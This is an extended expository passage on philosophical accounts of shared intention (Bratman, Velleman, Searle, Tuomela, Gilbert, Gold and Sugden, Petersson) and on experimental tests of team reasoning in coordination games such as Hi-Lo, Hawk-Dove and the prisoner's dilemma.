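The account is circular unless "walk" in the first condition means something that even strangers could do side by side. The second condition rules out a mafioso who says "we are going for a walk" and means to drag the other man along. The third rules out someone who intends that she and a friend go to New York but plans to trick the friend, who wants to drive, into taking the train. The stranger on Fifth Avenue fails most of the conditions. He expects all three people to keep walking, but he doesn't intend it, and he might even be looking for a way to hold the other two up.

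Suppose Ann and Ben share an intention of this kind to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 10, 8, 6 and 0, and Ann notices that she could get 10 by defecting. Her intention gives her some protection, because she should set aside options that conflict with it and, as a rational planner, should not reconsider it without a reason. But Bratman requires only an appropriate resistance to reconsideration. If Ann does reconsider and asks what is best for her, she will defect. The fifth condition helps when the activity takes time, because Ben will stop once he learns that Ann has stopped, so she can't leave the work to him and still enjoy the joint result. It doesn't help in a dilemma they play only once, because Ben learns that Ann has defected only after he has made his own choice.

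Bratman expects morality to account for many of the obligations between people who act together. They usually encourage each other to rely on them, and the encyclopedia cites Thomas Scanlon's principle that a person should live up to expectations she has deliberately created. For Bratman, such obligations often accompany a shared intention but are not part of it. For example, two admirers of Ayn Rand can sing a duet after telling each other "no obligations", and if one of them stops halfway, the other may be surprised but has no claim on her.

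### Whether one person can intend what "we" will do

Velleman doubted that anyone could have the intention in Bratman's first condition, because to intend something is to settle a question that is up to you. If one of two people intends that "we" lift a heavy sofa, she has settled what both of them will do, which leaves the other nothing to decide. If she leaves his part up to him, she hasn't settled whether they will lift the sofa. She may lift her end hoping that they will, but two people with the same hope don't yet share an intention.

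Bratman replies that each person can intend that they lift the sofa as long as each believes three things: that both intend it, that each will keep intending it only while she knows that the other does, and that they will lift the sofa if and only if both intend it. Each person's intention then helps settle whether they lift it by sustaining the other's intention, and neither overrides the other. Velleman saw this reply before his article was published and conceded in a footnote that it refuted his objection as he had first put it.

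The encyclopedia compares Bratman's lifters, who each predict the other's choice, to someone who intends to tan at the beach this afternoon because she can reasonably predict sunshine. It also raises the worry that predicting a partner's choice as one predicts the weather may be incompatible with acting with him. The worry does not seem fatal, because I may predict that an old friend will keep his word while still regarding him as free to break it.

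Bratman's reply has a bigger limitation for people who distrust each other, because it assumes that both intentions already exist. He says explicitly that each intention depends on the other to persist, not to begin. The lifters need to believe that both of them intend to lift, and two parties who have never cooperated may have no grounds for that belief. They then lack the same assurance that Sugden's team reasoners need.

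Velleman's own solution is a single intention that two people hold jointly, each stating half of it. He starts with a man in an armchair who says "I'm going out for a walk". Before he spoke, the man was too lethargic to get up, but now staying put would make his statement false, which gives him the extra motive he needs to go. Velleman thinks that a statement can itself be an intention if it brings about an action in this way and the speaker means it to. If one person says "I will if you will" and the other answers in the same words, their statements together amount to "We will".

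If each meant that he would act only if the other acted, both could stay at home and keep their word. Velleman therefore follows an early proposal by Margaret Gilbert and makes each person's action conditional on the other's being willing, and each statement expresses just that willingness. Bacharach and other critics still doubt that intentions that depend on each other settle anything, and Gilbert has disowned the conditional reading of her view. Even if the two statements do settle the matter, a dislike of having spoken falsely, which Velleman uses to show how words can move a speaker, is a weak motive compared with a large private gain.

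### Searle's and Tuomela's irreducible "we"

Searle thinks that no combination of individual intentions and beliefs amounts to a shared intention. He imagines business school graduates who have all learned Adam Smith's theory of the invisible hand. Each intends to help humanity by pursuing his own selfish interests and believes that the others intend the same. They have a common goal, matching intentions and correct beliefs about one another's intentions, yet they are not cooperating.

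In Searle's view, the graduates lack a we-intention. When two cooks make a hollandaise sauce, one stirring while the other pours, the one who stirs could express his intention as "We intend to make the sauce by means of me stirring". The intention is in his own head, but Searle treats its "we" as basic and does not try to break it down into anything that begins with "I".

A we-intention can exist without a partner. Someone who thinks she is helping to push a stalled car has one even if the man beside her is only stretching against it, or if she is hallucinating and nobody is there. Searle's account therefore explains little about what keeps people acting together. As the encyclopedia notes, he does not say how the participants' intentions must be related. If the cook who is stirring would rather watch television, he has whatever reason anyone has to finish what he intended to do, but the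 we-intention itself does not also bind him to the cook who is pouring.

The Finnish philosopher Raimo Tuomela tried to supply that tie. In 1988 he and Kaarlo Miller had analysed we-intentions in terms of individual intentions and beliefs, the kind of analysis Searle criticised with his business school example. Tuomela later distinguished between thinking and acting as a private person, which he called the I-mode, and thinking and acting as a member of a group, which he called the we-mode. If a club decides to paint its clubhouse, a member who helps in the we-mode does so because painting it is the club's plan, even if she has no private wish to have it painted. A member who helps because she personally wants the club to do well is still in the I-mode, specifically what Tuomela calls the pro-group I-mode.

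Tuomela sets three criteria for the we-mode: the members act for a reason that comes from the group, their goal is satisfied for one of them only if it is satisfied for all, and they are collectively committed to it. In *Response to Kirk Ludwig's paper Methodological Individualism, the We-mode, and Team reasoning*, he argues that a collective commitment is harder to give up than a set of private ones, because a member normally needs the group's permission to leave. He adds that members who take the group's point of view have less incentive to let others do the work. So a painter who is tempted to go home has to consider what the club has decided and whether it would release her, as well as what she would prefer to do.

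Individualists reply that the we-mode is less distinctive than it seems. Kirk Ludwig argues that an account built from individual intentions could meet all three criteria, and *Joint Actions: We-Mode and I-Mode* contends that Tuomela has not satisfactorily distinguished the we-mode from the pro-group I-mode. Tuomela answers that the two lead to different behaviour, with more free-riding in the pro-group I-mode, and that a group can keep its goals while its members change. But he also allows that private commitments may be just as hard to leave if they rest on a binding agreement. This is a large concession, because it suggests that the need for permission could come from the club members' agreement to paint, whichever mode they are in.

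### Gilbert's joint commitments

Gilbert's account centres on the tie between the participants. In her best-known example, Jack and Sue are walking together and Jack draws so far ahead that Sue can't keep up. Sue is entitled to rebuke him, and Gilbert infers that he had an obligation to notice and to slow down. If they had merely been walking along the same road, Sue would have had no grounds for complaint.

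Gilbert explains this by saying that Jack and Sue are jointly committed. In her view, people share an intention when they are jointly committed to intend something "as a body", that is, to act as far as possible like a single person who intends it. A joint commitment arises when each party openly expresses readiness for it, as when Gina says "Shall we go to the library this afternoon?" and Harry says "Sure". The parties need not make an explicit agreement. If Isobel tells Jake and Kirsten to go to London together, they can express their readiness by exchanging pleased glances and starting to work out the details. Gilbert holds that her account can also cover very large populations, whose members are parties only through some feature they have in common. The statements that AI executives made in 2026 about slowing down would have to express this kind of readiness to count as a joint commitment.

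Gilbert thinks that any account of shared intention should satisfy three criteria, and that accounts based on personal intentions have trouble with all of them:

- **Disjunction:** people can share an intention without each having a matching personal intention. If Gina and Harry have both privately gone off the idea of the library but neither has said so, they still intend to go.
- **Concurrence:** nobody can cancel or change the shared intention, or leave it, without the others' agreement.
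- **Obligation:** each party owes it to the others to act in keeping with the intention.

If Ann and Ben are jointly committed to cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, Ann can still defect for the extra 2, but she can't free herself from the commitment. Ben can release her but a passer-by can't, because she owes her cooperation to Ben. If she defects, on Bratman's account she may have changed her mind unreasonably or let down someone who relied on her, while on Gilbert's she has wronged Ben simply by withdrawing without his agreement.

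Bratman doubts that people who act together always have such obligations. He imagines a pillager and a lazy plunderer raiding a village together. Since nobody should be looting, it is hard to see how the plunderer could owe the pillager more effort in the search for loot. It is also hard to see how a slave could owe it to his master to continue an activity the master forced him to join, even if the master insists that he has no right to stop. Bratman calls some of these claims on the other party "bluff", a word he borrows from Bernard Williams.

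Gilbert replies that the obligation is real but not moral. It comes with the joint commitment, so it exists even among looters and even when one party has coerced the other. This saves her claim that every shared intention carries an obligation, but it gives the obligation less force than it first seemed to have. If one looter owes another his best efforts but has no moral reason to make them, he may reasonably ask why he should care what he owes. Someone who keeps her part of a decent agreement despite strong temptation is probably moved by the moral obligation that Bratman also recognises. Still, Gilbert better explains why Sue in particular may complain to Jack or release him from his obligation.

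Another doubt is about how the commitment begins, since people may all express their readiness and still not commit themselves. Some critics also find the account circular, because openly exchanging expressions of readiness seems to be something people do together, which would already need a joint commitment. Gilbert treats joint commitment as a basic idea that she cannot define in simpler terms, which invites the complaint that it renames the obligation instead of explaining it.

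Many philosophers also think Gilbert's rule that nobody may leave without the others' agreement is too strict. Abraham Roth has suggested a looser rule, in which any participant may revise the intention when circumstances change, and the others go along with the revision unless they think she has made a mistake. This fits everyday walks better than Gilbert's rule. It would work less well for parties with conflicting interests, since each would be tempted to decide that circumstances had changed.

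### Selecting an option or carrying it out

Each of these accounts assumes that there is already something for "us" to do. In Hi-Lo, that leaves out the part game theorists find puzzling. Suppose Ann and Ben each intend that they both choose low, partly because the other intends it, and are ready to help each other do so. Their plans fit together, and all of this is common knowledge. They can meet all of Bratman's conditions and still get 1 each when they could have had 2. Gina and Harry could likewise be jointly committed to the worse of two libraries.

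A shared intention guides smaller choices within the plan. If two people intend to paint their house together, but one plans to paint it all green and the other all purple, Bratman's third condition requires them to resolve the conflict. Either colour would resolve it, and the condition doesn't favour one over the other. Bratman says that a shared intention provides a framework for bargaining, but the painters still have to bargain. They don't need to share a standard for what is best. According to the encyclopedia, legislators from rival parties can pass a law together even if each side finds the other's reasons unacceptable.

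People can also share an intention to choose by following a procedure, and the result then depends heavily on which procedure they use. The encyclopedia adapts a case from the philosopher Philip Pettit, in which three colleagues must decide whether to take the train from the airport. They agree that they should take it only if it is safe enough, quick enough and scenic enough.

| | Safe enough? | Quick enough? | Scenic enough? | Take the train? |
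|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | yes | no | yes | no |
| **Ben** | no | yes | yes | no |
| **Carol** | yes | yes | no | no |
| **Majority** | yes | yes | yes | no |

They unanimously reject the train if they vote on it directly, but they take it if they vote on the three questions and act on the answers, even though none of them thinks they should. Pettit argues that a group that follows the second procedure can have a mind of its own. A more cautious explanation is that each member accepts the result because they intend the group to be consistent. On either view, the colleagues had to settle on a procedure before they could use it to choose.

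### The Hawk-Dove case

In *Collective Intentions and Team Agency*, Gold and Sugden (2007) argue that philosophers have misidentified what makes an intention collective. They mainly criticize Tuomela and Miller's (1988) analysis. The core of that analysis is that Ann has a we-intention to do something with Ben if she intends to do her part, believes Ben will do his, believes Ben believes she will do hers, and so on.

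Gold and Sugden test this on Hawk-Dove, a game in which two people come into conflict over something valuable. A player who chooses dove offers to share it and backs down if the other demands everything. A player who chooses hawk demands everything and is ready to fight.

| | Ben: dove | Ben: hawk |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: dove** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Ann: hawk** | 3, 0 | −5, −5 |

Suppose everyone knows that, in encounters like this one, the person in Ann's position almost always chooses hawk and the person in Ben's almost always chooses dove. Ann intends to choose hawk because she expects Ben to back down, and Ben intends to choose dove because he expects a fight if he stands firm. Each intends to do one part of (hawk, dove), believes the other person will do the other part, and knows that the other believes the same. Tuomela and Miller's core analysis therefore implies that Ann and Ben have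 a we-intention to let Ann take everything.

The same thing happens in the prisoner's dilemma. If two fishers each intend to overfish and expect the other to do the same, they seem to have a we-intention to ruin their fishery. Tuomela and Miller's analysis has some protection against this result because it requires each person to act with the aim of making the joint action succeed, and a fisher who overfishes does so only for his own benefit. Gold and Sugden accept that this requirement may exclude the fishers' case but find it unclear how it excludes Hawk-Dove. Tuomela and Miller also restrict their analysis to "joint social actions", which assumes part of what they set out to explain.

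Gold and Sugden think that Searle's and Bratman's basic accounts have the same weakness, but the example is less convincing against Bratman. Ben gets nothing from (hawk, dove) and would get 2 if Ann chose dove instead, so he would be glad to see her fail to do her part. He expects the outcome without intending it, much like the stranger on Fifth Avenue. A better test for Bratman is a convention that suits both people, such as always choosing low in Hi-Lo. Each then wants the other to do his part, and it is much harder to say whether they share an intention or are just two individuals responding as well as they can to each other's habits.

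Gold and Sugden propose to decide such cases by looking at how people formed their intentions. They call a shared intention a "collective intention" and define it as one that results from team reasoning. In Hawk-Dove, Ann reasons that hawk will almost certainly get her 3 and dove only 2. This is individual reasoning, so she and Ben have no collective intention. If they had asked what was best for the pair on average, they would have chosen (dove, dove), which gives them 2 each instead of an average of 1.5.

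The same behaviour can therefore be collective in one case and individual in another. If Ann and Ben both choose high in Hi-Lo, their intentions are individual if each does so because the other seems equally likely to choose either option, but collective if each does so as a part of the best profile for the two of them. The proposal also fills a gap in the account of Searle, who said that the cook's intention to stir derives from the intention to make the sauce together but did not fully explain how. In team reasoning, the cook derives it by first working out what "we" should do and then inferring his own part.

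On this proposal, a shared intention selects the best option, or at least results from reasoning that does. It is less clear why people would keep the intention afterwards. Gold and Sugden say that having an intention seems to imply not reasoning again, except under special circumstances. A team reasoner who is tempted to defect will still do her part as long as she doesn't reopen the question, or reopens it as "we". If she starts thinking as an "I", having formed her intention by team reasoning gives her no reason to keep it. Gilbert's theory of shared intention may help here. Gold and Sugden suggest that it fits their framework if identifying with a group is a conscious act of commitment. It would then be rational for Ann to do her part because she had committed herself to it.

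### Shared intentions that nobody reasoned their way to

Some shared intentions seem to arise without any reasoning. Bratman mentions an audience that breaks into applause after an outstanding performance, with no signal beforehand. For this reason, Tuomela, and later David Schweikard and Hans Bernhard Schmid, have objected to the idea that team reasoning produces shared intentions.

Gold replies that much depends on what "reasoning" means. Philosophers often use the word for conscious deliberation, but decision theorists normally do not. A person can catch a ball without consciously working out where it will land, and perhaps she can join in the applause without consciously working out what "we" should do. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the proposal harder to check. Under the proposal, whether an intention is collective depends on the kind of reasoning that produced it. If that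 reasoning can be unconscious, neither an observer nor the person herself may be able to tell which kind it was.

Elisabeth Pacherie thinks team reasoning has an advantage in explaining how young children act together. Children do this before they have a sophisticated grasp of other people's minds. In her view, they could not meet Bratman's or Gilbert's conditions, which require each participant to keep track of what the others intend and know. Thinking as a "we", as Bacharach describes it, is less demanding.

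### Petersson on the change of agency

Gold and Sugden hope to fit Bratman's theory into their own. They treat his kind of shared intention as the counterpart of group identification, in that it commits people to acting together, and those people then use team reasoning to work out how best to do it. Petersson's *Team Reasoning and Collective Intentionality* (2016) gives a reason to doubt that the two theories fit together this well.

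He relies on Bacharach's distinction between a team reasoner and a team benefactor. A team benefactor wants what is best for her group but still asks "What should I do for us?" Two benefactors who play Hi-Lo face the usual regress, and to escape it they have to think of the agent as "we" instead of "I".

Bratman's participants have intentions of the form "I intend that we walk". The "we" appears in what each of them intends, but each still forms the intention from her own point of view, and Petersson therefore judges them to be benefactors. They can end up at (low, low), a worse outcome than they could have reached, without violating any norm of individual planning. Petersson doesn't count this against Bratman, who never claimed to solve Hi-Lo. But it is a reason not to use Bratman's shared intention as a stand-in for group identification, since it lacks the group's point of view, which team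 reasoning needs.

Petersson's argument matters more for Tuomela, because Hakli, Miller and Tuomela (2010), in *Two Kinds of We-Reasoning*, argue that the we-mode gives Bacharach's theory a philosophical framework and that Bacharach's mathematical results support Tuomela's theory. Petersson goes through Tuomela's published conditions and finds that a team benefactor can satisfy them. Ann can intend to do her part of (low, low) as her part, believe that Ben will do his, believe that they both believe this, and intend to do her part partly for these reasons. She can also see herself as acting for the pair, since low is the best she can do for them if Ben chooses low. None of the conditions requires her to ask what "we" should do.

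Tuomela says elsewhere that the we-mode depends on a background "we-perspective", and that his conditions are meant to clarify the idea without strictly defining it. Petersson agrees that the perspective is central to how Tuomela uses the we-mode, but objects that the conditions leave it out, so they can't explain the feature that is supposed to make the difference in Hi-Lo.

Petersson proposes treating the "we" as part of the perspective from which a person intends something. Someone who has just been on the phone to her family may say "It's raining" and mean that it is raining at home. She is right only if it is raining there, although her words don't mention the place. An intention also has a perspective, because it succeeds only if the right agent acts. If I intend to turn a page, my intention doesn't succeed if the wind turns it. Petersson suggests that an intention in Ann's head can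 have the pair as its agent, so that it succeeds only if the pair acts. Ann needs no theory of groups for this, and the group need not be part of what she intends.

If he is right, people can't simply decide to share an intention of this kind, any more than they can decide to adopt Bacharach's "we" frame. Tuomela, by contrast, believes a person can sometimes choose the we-mode on rational grounds. Petersson compares the switch to going from fearing that something will happen to hoping that it will, a change people can influence but not make at will. He also cites Pacherie's argument that, for players in a prisoner's dilemma, choosing between the "I" question and the "we" question would itself be a dilemma with the same payoffs.

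A newer formal result suggests that the change of agency matters less than Petersson and Bacharach suppose. *Beyond team-directed reasoning* shows that team-directed reasoning recommends the same actions as a certain kind of individual intention, and that in some situations it fails to secure cooperation where intentions that merely favour the group succeed. The paper also proposes participatory intentions, and proves that they guarantee a best group action whenever team-directed reasoning or group-favouring intentions do. Thinking as a group therefore does not always work better than caring about the group, even though caring is not enough in Hi-Lo, and two people who want to act together may have reason to do both.

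## Experiments on whether people reason as a team

Gold and Sugden propose that whether an intention is collective or individual depends on the reasoning that produced it. But experimenters usually see only what people choose. A choice is good evidence of team reasoning only if people who reason in other ways would have chosen something else. Choices in the two games that first made the theory attractive are weak evidence by this standard.

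### Why the classic games are weak tests

Gold points to two plain Hi-Lo tasks in *Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010), where 54 of 56 participants chose high. Many low choices would have counted against team reasoning, but level-k reasoners choose high too, so the result cannot favour one theory over the other. With 96 percent already choosing high, there is also almost no room to detect an improvement from getting people to think as a group.

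In prisoner's dilemmas played once for money, people typically cooperate 40 to 50 percent of the time. David Sally's review of experiments from 1958 to 1992 is a standard source for cooperation rates. Researchers don't find universal defection, which would have counted against Bacharach's claim that some people see the game as "ours". But cooperation alone doesn't show that people reason as a team, because it has other possible explanations. Gold notes that people who identify with a group also tend to like its other members more and to expect more cooperation from them. If an experimenter makes strangers feel like a group and they cooperate more, they may be reasoning as a team, but they may also care more about each other's money, or be readier to cooperate because they expect the same in return.

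Karpus and Gold describe another difficulty, which affects every test. To test whether people team reason in a particular game, the experimenter has to assume that it is the kind of game in which they might, and that she knows what the team would be trying to achieve. If the prediction fails, a defender of the theory can blame either assumption. It is therefore important to ask of each experiment what result would have counted against the theory.

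### The collective choice against the individual one

Colman, Pulford and Rose (2008), in *Collective rationality in interactive decisions*, looked for games in which the best choice for the pair is not an equilibrium. Their 81 participants, mostly students, first read four short stories. After each story, a participant chose among five ways of assigning money to herself and to an unknown partner in the room. She could earn what she assigned to herself plus what her partner assigned to her. The table compares the option with the largest total to the option that gave the most to the person choosing.

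| Story | Extra money for oneself from the individual option | Loss to the partner | Chose the collective option | Chose the individual option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Collecting for charity** | £1 | £2 | 59% | 35% |
| **Collecting for a campaign against a GM crop site** | £2 | £3 | 49% | 36% |
| **Prize draw** | £1 | £4 | 23% | 54% |
| **Online poker** | £1 | £3 | 22% | 59% |

Colman and colleagues meant the two stories about collecting money to make participants think of a shared cause, and the other two to make them think of individual gain. They told participants that the stories were only meant to help them understand the payoffs. In both stories about collecting money, more people chose the collective option than the individual one, although the difference in the GM story was not statistically significant. A majority for the individual option in these stories would have counted against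 the theory.

The payoffs make the effect of the stories more impressive. Suppose a participant cares about her partner's money to some fixed degree. She should take the collective option in the charity story if she values a pound for her partner more than half as much as a pound for herself, and in the prize draw if she values it more than a quarter as much. Fixed concern for others therefore predicts more collective choices in the prize draw than in the charity story, but there were fewer than half as many. The stories evidently changed something, perhaps who people thought was making the choice, but perhaps only how much they cared about the partner or what they thought was decent behaviour at a charity collection and at a card table.

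The same 81 people then played five games without stories. Each player chose C, D or E. In every game the pair did best if both chose C, and the only equilibrium was for both to choose E. This is the fifth game, with payoffs in pounds.

| | Ben: C | Ben: D | Ben: E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann: C** | 8, 8 | 5, 5 | 5, 9 |
| **Ann: D** | 5, 5 | 6, 6 | 6, 7 |
| **Ann: E** | 9, 5 | 7, 6 | 7, 7 |

In all five games, more than half of the players chose C. Orthodox game theory recommends E, and if most players had chosen it, that would have been clear evidence against team reasoning.

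| Game | C (best for the pair) | D | E (equilibrium) | Best reply to a partner who picks at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 53% | 32% | 15% | D |
| **2** | 57% | 4% | 40% | E |
| **3** | 56% | 40% | 5% | C or D |
| **4** | 86% | 6% | 7% | C |
| **5** | 54% | 0% | 46% | E |

The last column, worked out from the payoffs, is relevant to the main published criticism, which is Sugden's. He suggested that the results are what we would expect if 50 percent of the players were team reasoners, 40 percent gave the best reply to a partner choosing at random, and 10 percent chose at random. With that mix, 53 percent should choose C and 43 percent E in games 2 and 5, which is close to what happened. The mix also explains why game 4 stands out, since C is both the team's choice and the best reply to a random partner in that game. Colman and colleagues attributed the strong result in game 4 partly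 to the larger gain from joint C over joint E, but game 1 offers the same gain and only 53 percent chose C in it. The mix fits game 1 less well, since it predicts that 43 percent would choose D and only 3 percent E.

So the criticism undermines the 86 percent figure but not the other evidence. It still relies on half the players being team reasoners, or behaving like them. In game 5, E is better for a player whatever her partner does, so an individualist would choose C only by picking at random. Players picking at random would choose D as often as C, but nobody chose D.

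Altruism is harder to rule out. In each game, 76 to 88 percent of those who chose C said they expected their partner to choose it too. In game 5, a player who expected this could gain £1 by switching to E, but her partner would lose £3, and she may stay with C to avoid causing that loss. The stated expectations do matter for Sugden's theory, since people choosing C while expecting their partners to choose E would have been evidence against it. But participants reported their expectations alongside their choices, and some may have assumed that others would do what they had done.

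Colman, Pulford and Lawrence ran twelve more games in 2014, and Karpus and Gold describe the results as mixed. In one game, the players get 3 each if both choose A, and 2 and 5 if both choose C. A team should aim for C if it wants the highest total, but for A if it measures the benefit its members share. Because the team's goal is uncertain, neither choice can confirm or refute the theory. The games were also complicated enough that some players may have given up and picked at random.

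### Making Hi-Lo harder

Games in which the players always get the same payoff avoid both problems. Altruism makes no difference, because whatever helps one player helps the other equally. There is also little doubt about what the team wants. Experimenters still have to make the game hard enough that the theories predict different choices.

Bardsley and colleagues did this by adding options. In a typical game, the players got 10 each if they matched on any of four options, 9 each if they matched on a fifth, and nothing otherwise. The options had labels, but none that stood out. A player who expects her partner to pick at random should choose one of the 10s, which are worth 2 to her on average, compared with 1.8 for the 9. A player who expects her partner to reason in that way should also choose a 10. Two team reasoners would notice that they can't agree on which 10 to choose. If each picked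 a 10 at random, they would match a quarter of the time and average 2.5 each, so they would both choose the 9, which is unique and guarantees a match.

A majority for the 10s would therefore have counted against team reasoning. Bardsley and colleagues ran the experiment in Amsterdam and in Nottingham. In Amsterdam large majorities chose the 9, and they concluded that this strongly supports team reasoning. In Nottingham people chose all the options about equally often, so most of them chose a 10. Bardsley and colleagues concluded that this result supports cognitive hierarchy theory, the close relative of level-k, though neither theory predicts such an even spread.

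The most likely explanation is the word tasks that participants did between the number games. In Amsterdam these had odd-one-out answers, which may have prompted people to coordinate on the only 9. The Nottingham tasks gave more scope for picking a favourite, and a 10 is a more natural favourite than a 9. Bardsley and colleagues offered this only as speculation. If they are right, whether people find the team's solution can depend on what they were doing a few minutes earlier.

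The word tasks also provide some evidence. Level-k theorists usually explain focal points by saying that some options attract people who are not thinking strategically, and that everyone else responds to this. Experimenters can test this explanation by asking people to pick an option when nothing depends on it, then comparing those picks with what people choose when they need to match. The two sometimes differ. People are unlikely to pick a sad face among smiling ones as their favourite, but they often coordinate well on labels with uniquely negative associations. This suggests that people look for an option that would work for both of them, although level-k theorists have proposed another interpretation.

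Bardsley and Ule, in *Focal Points Revisited* (2017), used a different method, in which players could lose as well as gain. In a game of this kind, matching on A might give each player 10, matching on B 9 and matching on C 8. A mismatch gives nothing, except that both players lose 10 if one chooses A and the other C. Against a partner who picks at random, A is worth 0 on average and B is worth 3, so individual reasoners who start by assuming a random partner choose B at every level of reasoning. The pair still does best if both choose A. Avoiding the best but risky option would have counted against team reasoning, but team reasoning was the most common pattern in the choices, and best replies to random play did not account for them.

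### How small payoff differences disturb coordination

In real situations, people rarely get identical payoffs, and even a slight difference can make them much worse at coordinating. Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich showed this in 2008 with students at the University of Chicago. Two players had to choose the same label, either "Sears Tower" or "AT&T Building". The Sears Tower is a famous local landmark, and with equal payoffs players matched on it very often. But when one player got slightly more for matching on one building and the other player got slightly more for matching on the other, they matched no more often than by chance.

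This result is the hardest for the simple version of team reasoning to explain. The tower stands out just as much when the payoffs differ slightly, and a pair that fails to match gets nothing, so a team would still choose it. Level-k theory can explain the result if unsophisticated players favor their own larger payoff and use the label only to break a tie, because a small difference then leads the two players to choose different buildings. Bacharach could say that the conflict stops people thinking as "we", but his own criteria imply that it should not, since nobody in these games can gain by deserting a partner who is trying to match, and the players' payoffs rise and fall almost together. The effect may be weaker when people see the game as bargaining. In a later study by Isoni and colleagues that used this framing, conflict still reduced matching, but players did better than chance.

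Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, tested which differences matter. In the experiment, 126 students at the University of Trento each played 18 games with changing partners and learned no results until the end. Every game showed three circles on a screen, and a pair earned money only if both players chose the same one. Two of the circles were mirror images, such as one with €10 for you and €9 for the other player, and one with the reverse. The third was different from both.

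Team reasoners should choose the third circle in all the games. If Ann and Ben aim for the mirror-image circles in the example, they have no way to settle on one, so they match half the time and average €4.75 each. The third circle, worth €9 to each, is much better because they can be sure of matching on it. An individual who expects her partner to choose at random instead chooses the circle that pays her €10. If both players do this, they choose different circles and get nothing.

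| Mirror-image circles | Third circle | Do level-k reasoners choose the third? | Players who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 9) and (9, 10) | (11, 11) | yes | 97% |
| (11, 9) and (9, 11) | (10, 10) | no | 89% |
| (10, 9) and (9, 10) | (9, 9) | no | 69% |
| (12, 9) and (9, 12) | (11, 10) | no | 69% |
| (10, 9) and (9, 10) | (8, 8) | no | 44% |
| (11, 10) and (10, 11) | (12, 9) | half of them | 20% |
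| (10, 10) and (10, 10) | (9, 9) | no | 14% |
| (10, 9) and (9, 10) | (9, 8) | no | 6% |
| (10, 9) and (9, 10) | (8, 7) | no | 2% |

The third and eighth rows differ by one euro. When the third circle gives both players €9, 69 percent choose it, but only 6 percent do when it gives one of them €8 instead. The change matters little for a team, because a certain €9 for one player and €8 for the other is still far better than an even chance of getting €10 for one and €9 for the other.

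Faillo and colleagues tested team reasoning by checking whether more players chose the third circle than the one in three expected from random picking. The theory passed this modest test in 11 games and failed in the other seven, where significantly fewer than one in three chose the circle. Level-k theory passed the corresponding test in 12 games. The two theories made opposite predictions in nine games, and team reasoning was right in four of them and level-k in five. Both theories were wrong in two of the other games.

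The failures follow a pattern. People were more likely to choose the third circle if it treated the two players equally, and less likely if both players would have done better by matching on either of the others. People sometimes choose the equal outcome even when it pays both players less. In an experiment by Bett, Poulsen and Poulsen, reported by Faillo and colleagues, each of the two mirror-image outcomes paid one player 6 and the other 7, while the third paid both the same. Everyone chose the third when it paid each player 6.5 or 6, and 78 percent still chose it when it paid 5, less than either player could get from any other match.

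Two rival explanations of these choices fail. A dislike of inequality could explain why 69 percent chose (9, 9) only if it were so strong that a player would rather throw away a euro than have one more than her partner. Using the circles' positions on the screen to choose between two identical 10s would be better than a sure 9 only if each player were at least 95 percent likely to pick the same circle. In the arrangement with the clearest bias, the players who did not choose the third circle split 218 to 129 between the other two, so a pair of these players would have matched only 53 percent of the time.

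The swing from 2 percent to 89 percent across the nine contested games means that most players must have chosen like a team reasoner in some games and like a level-k reasoner in others. Fewer than 10 percent could have been team reasoners throughout. This fits Bacharach's view that the situation prompts a way of thinking better than it fits any theory that sorts people into fixed types, but the features that mattered were not quite those he listed.

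A defender of team reasoning can also dispute what the team was trying to achieve. Karpus and Gold do so for a pilot version of the experiment, in which 18 percent of players chose (9, 9) over two outcomes of (10, 10). They suggest that a team may first discard any outcome that is worse for both players than another, and only then look for a way to match. Such a team would discard (9, 9) and have to guess between the two outcomes of (10, 10). If so, most of the players who failed the test were team reasoners. This is somewhat plausible psychologically, but the team would be discarding the only outcome on which it could be sure to match. Team reasoning would also predict the same choices as level-k reasoning in the very games where a test needs their predictions to differ. Faillo and colleagues consider a similar idea, that naive team reasoners overlook how hard it is to match on one of two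 identical outcomes. They think this could explain the main patterns in their data, but not how small conflicts affect people's use of landmarks.

The pilot is also evidence against the idea that aligned payoffs prompt team reasoning. The players' payoffs were perfectly aligned both in the game where 18 percent chose the third option and in one where 96 percent did.

### From choices to reasoning

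Some people in some games choose in line with the theory of team reasoning, and neither selfish best replies nor random picking explains their choices. But these choices don't show that they asked themselves "what should we do?" The 69 percent who chose (9, 9) may have seen it as the best plan for the pair. They may also have guessed that their partner would notice the odd one out and choose it, and then given the best reply to that guess, which is individual reasoning.

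Experiments that change people's sense of belonging to a group test team reasoning more directly. Colman and colleagues cite studies from the 1980s in which a stronger group identity greatly increased cooperation in social dilemmas, the many-player relatives of the prisoner's dilemma. If cooperation had not changed, that would have been evidence against Bacharach's theory. The increase supports the theory only weakly, since people may have cooperated because they liked the other members or expected them to cooperate. De Cremer and Van Vugt tried to separate some of these causes in three experiments, reported in 1999. They concluded that group identity may increase cooperation by making people value the collective good more, rather than by making them trust each other more. This is somewhat at odds with the explanation from expectations, but it is equally consistent with team reasoning and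 with individuals who want what is best for the group but still ask "what should I do?"

Bacharach and Gerardo Guerra designed a test without this weakness, using Hi-Lo. They wanted to make the worse option stand out, for instance by naming it "rose" and telling players that most people in earlier experiments had chosen "rose". If enough players then chose the worse option, they could test whether a sense of group identity made more players choose high. Greater concern for the partner could not explain such an increase, since it makes no difference in Hi-Lo. They ran only a small pilot, and Gold describes its support for team reasoning as modest.

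Van Elten and Penczynski (2015) had players of coordination games send recommendations to other players, and inferred the senders' reasoning from the texts. Very few messages mentioned the difficulty of matching on one of two identical outcomes. This is evidence against the idea that people consciously work out the team's best plan in games like Faillo's. It is not decisive, because Bacharach never expected people to be able to report the principles they reason by.

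A better experiment would combine these methods. Karpus and Gold propose giving people a task that gets them thinking either as a group or as individuals, followed by a simple coordination game in which the team's best option is obvious. Individual reasoners should also choose differently from team reasoners in this game, as in Bardsley and Ule's, and the payoffs should be equal so that altruism has no effect. But if both players do the group task, each has reason to expect something different of the other, and that alone might change an individual reasoner's choice. To prevent this, the experimenter could give the group task to only one player in each pair and tell her that her partner has spent the time on something unrelated. Before she chooses, the experimenter could ask her to state what she expects of her partner and to write a recommendation.

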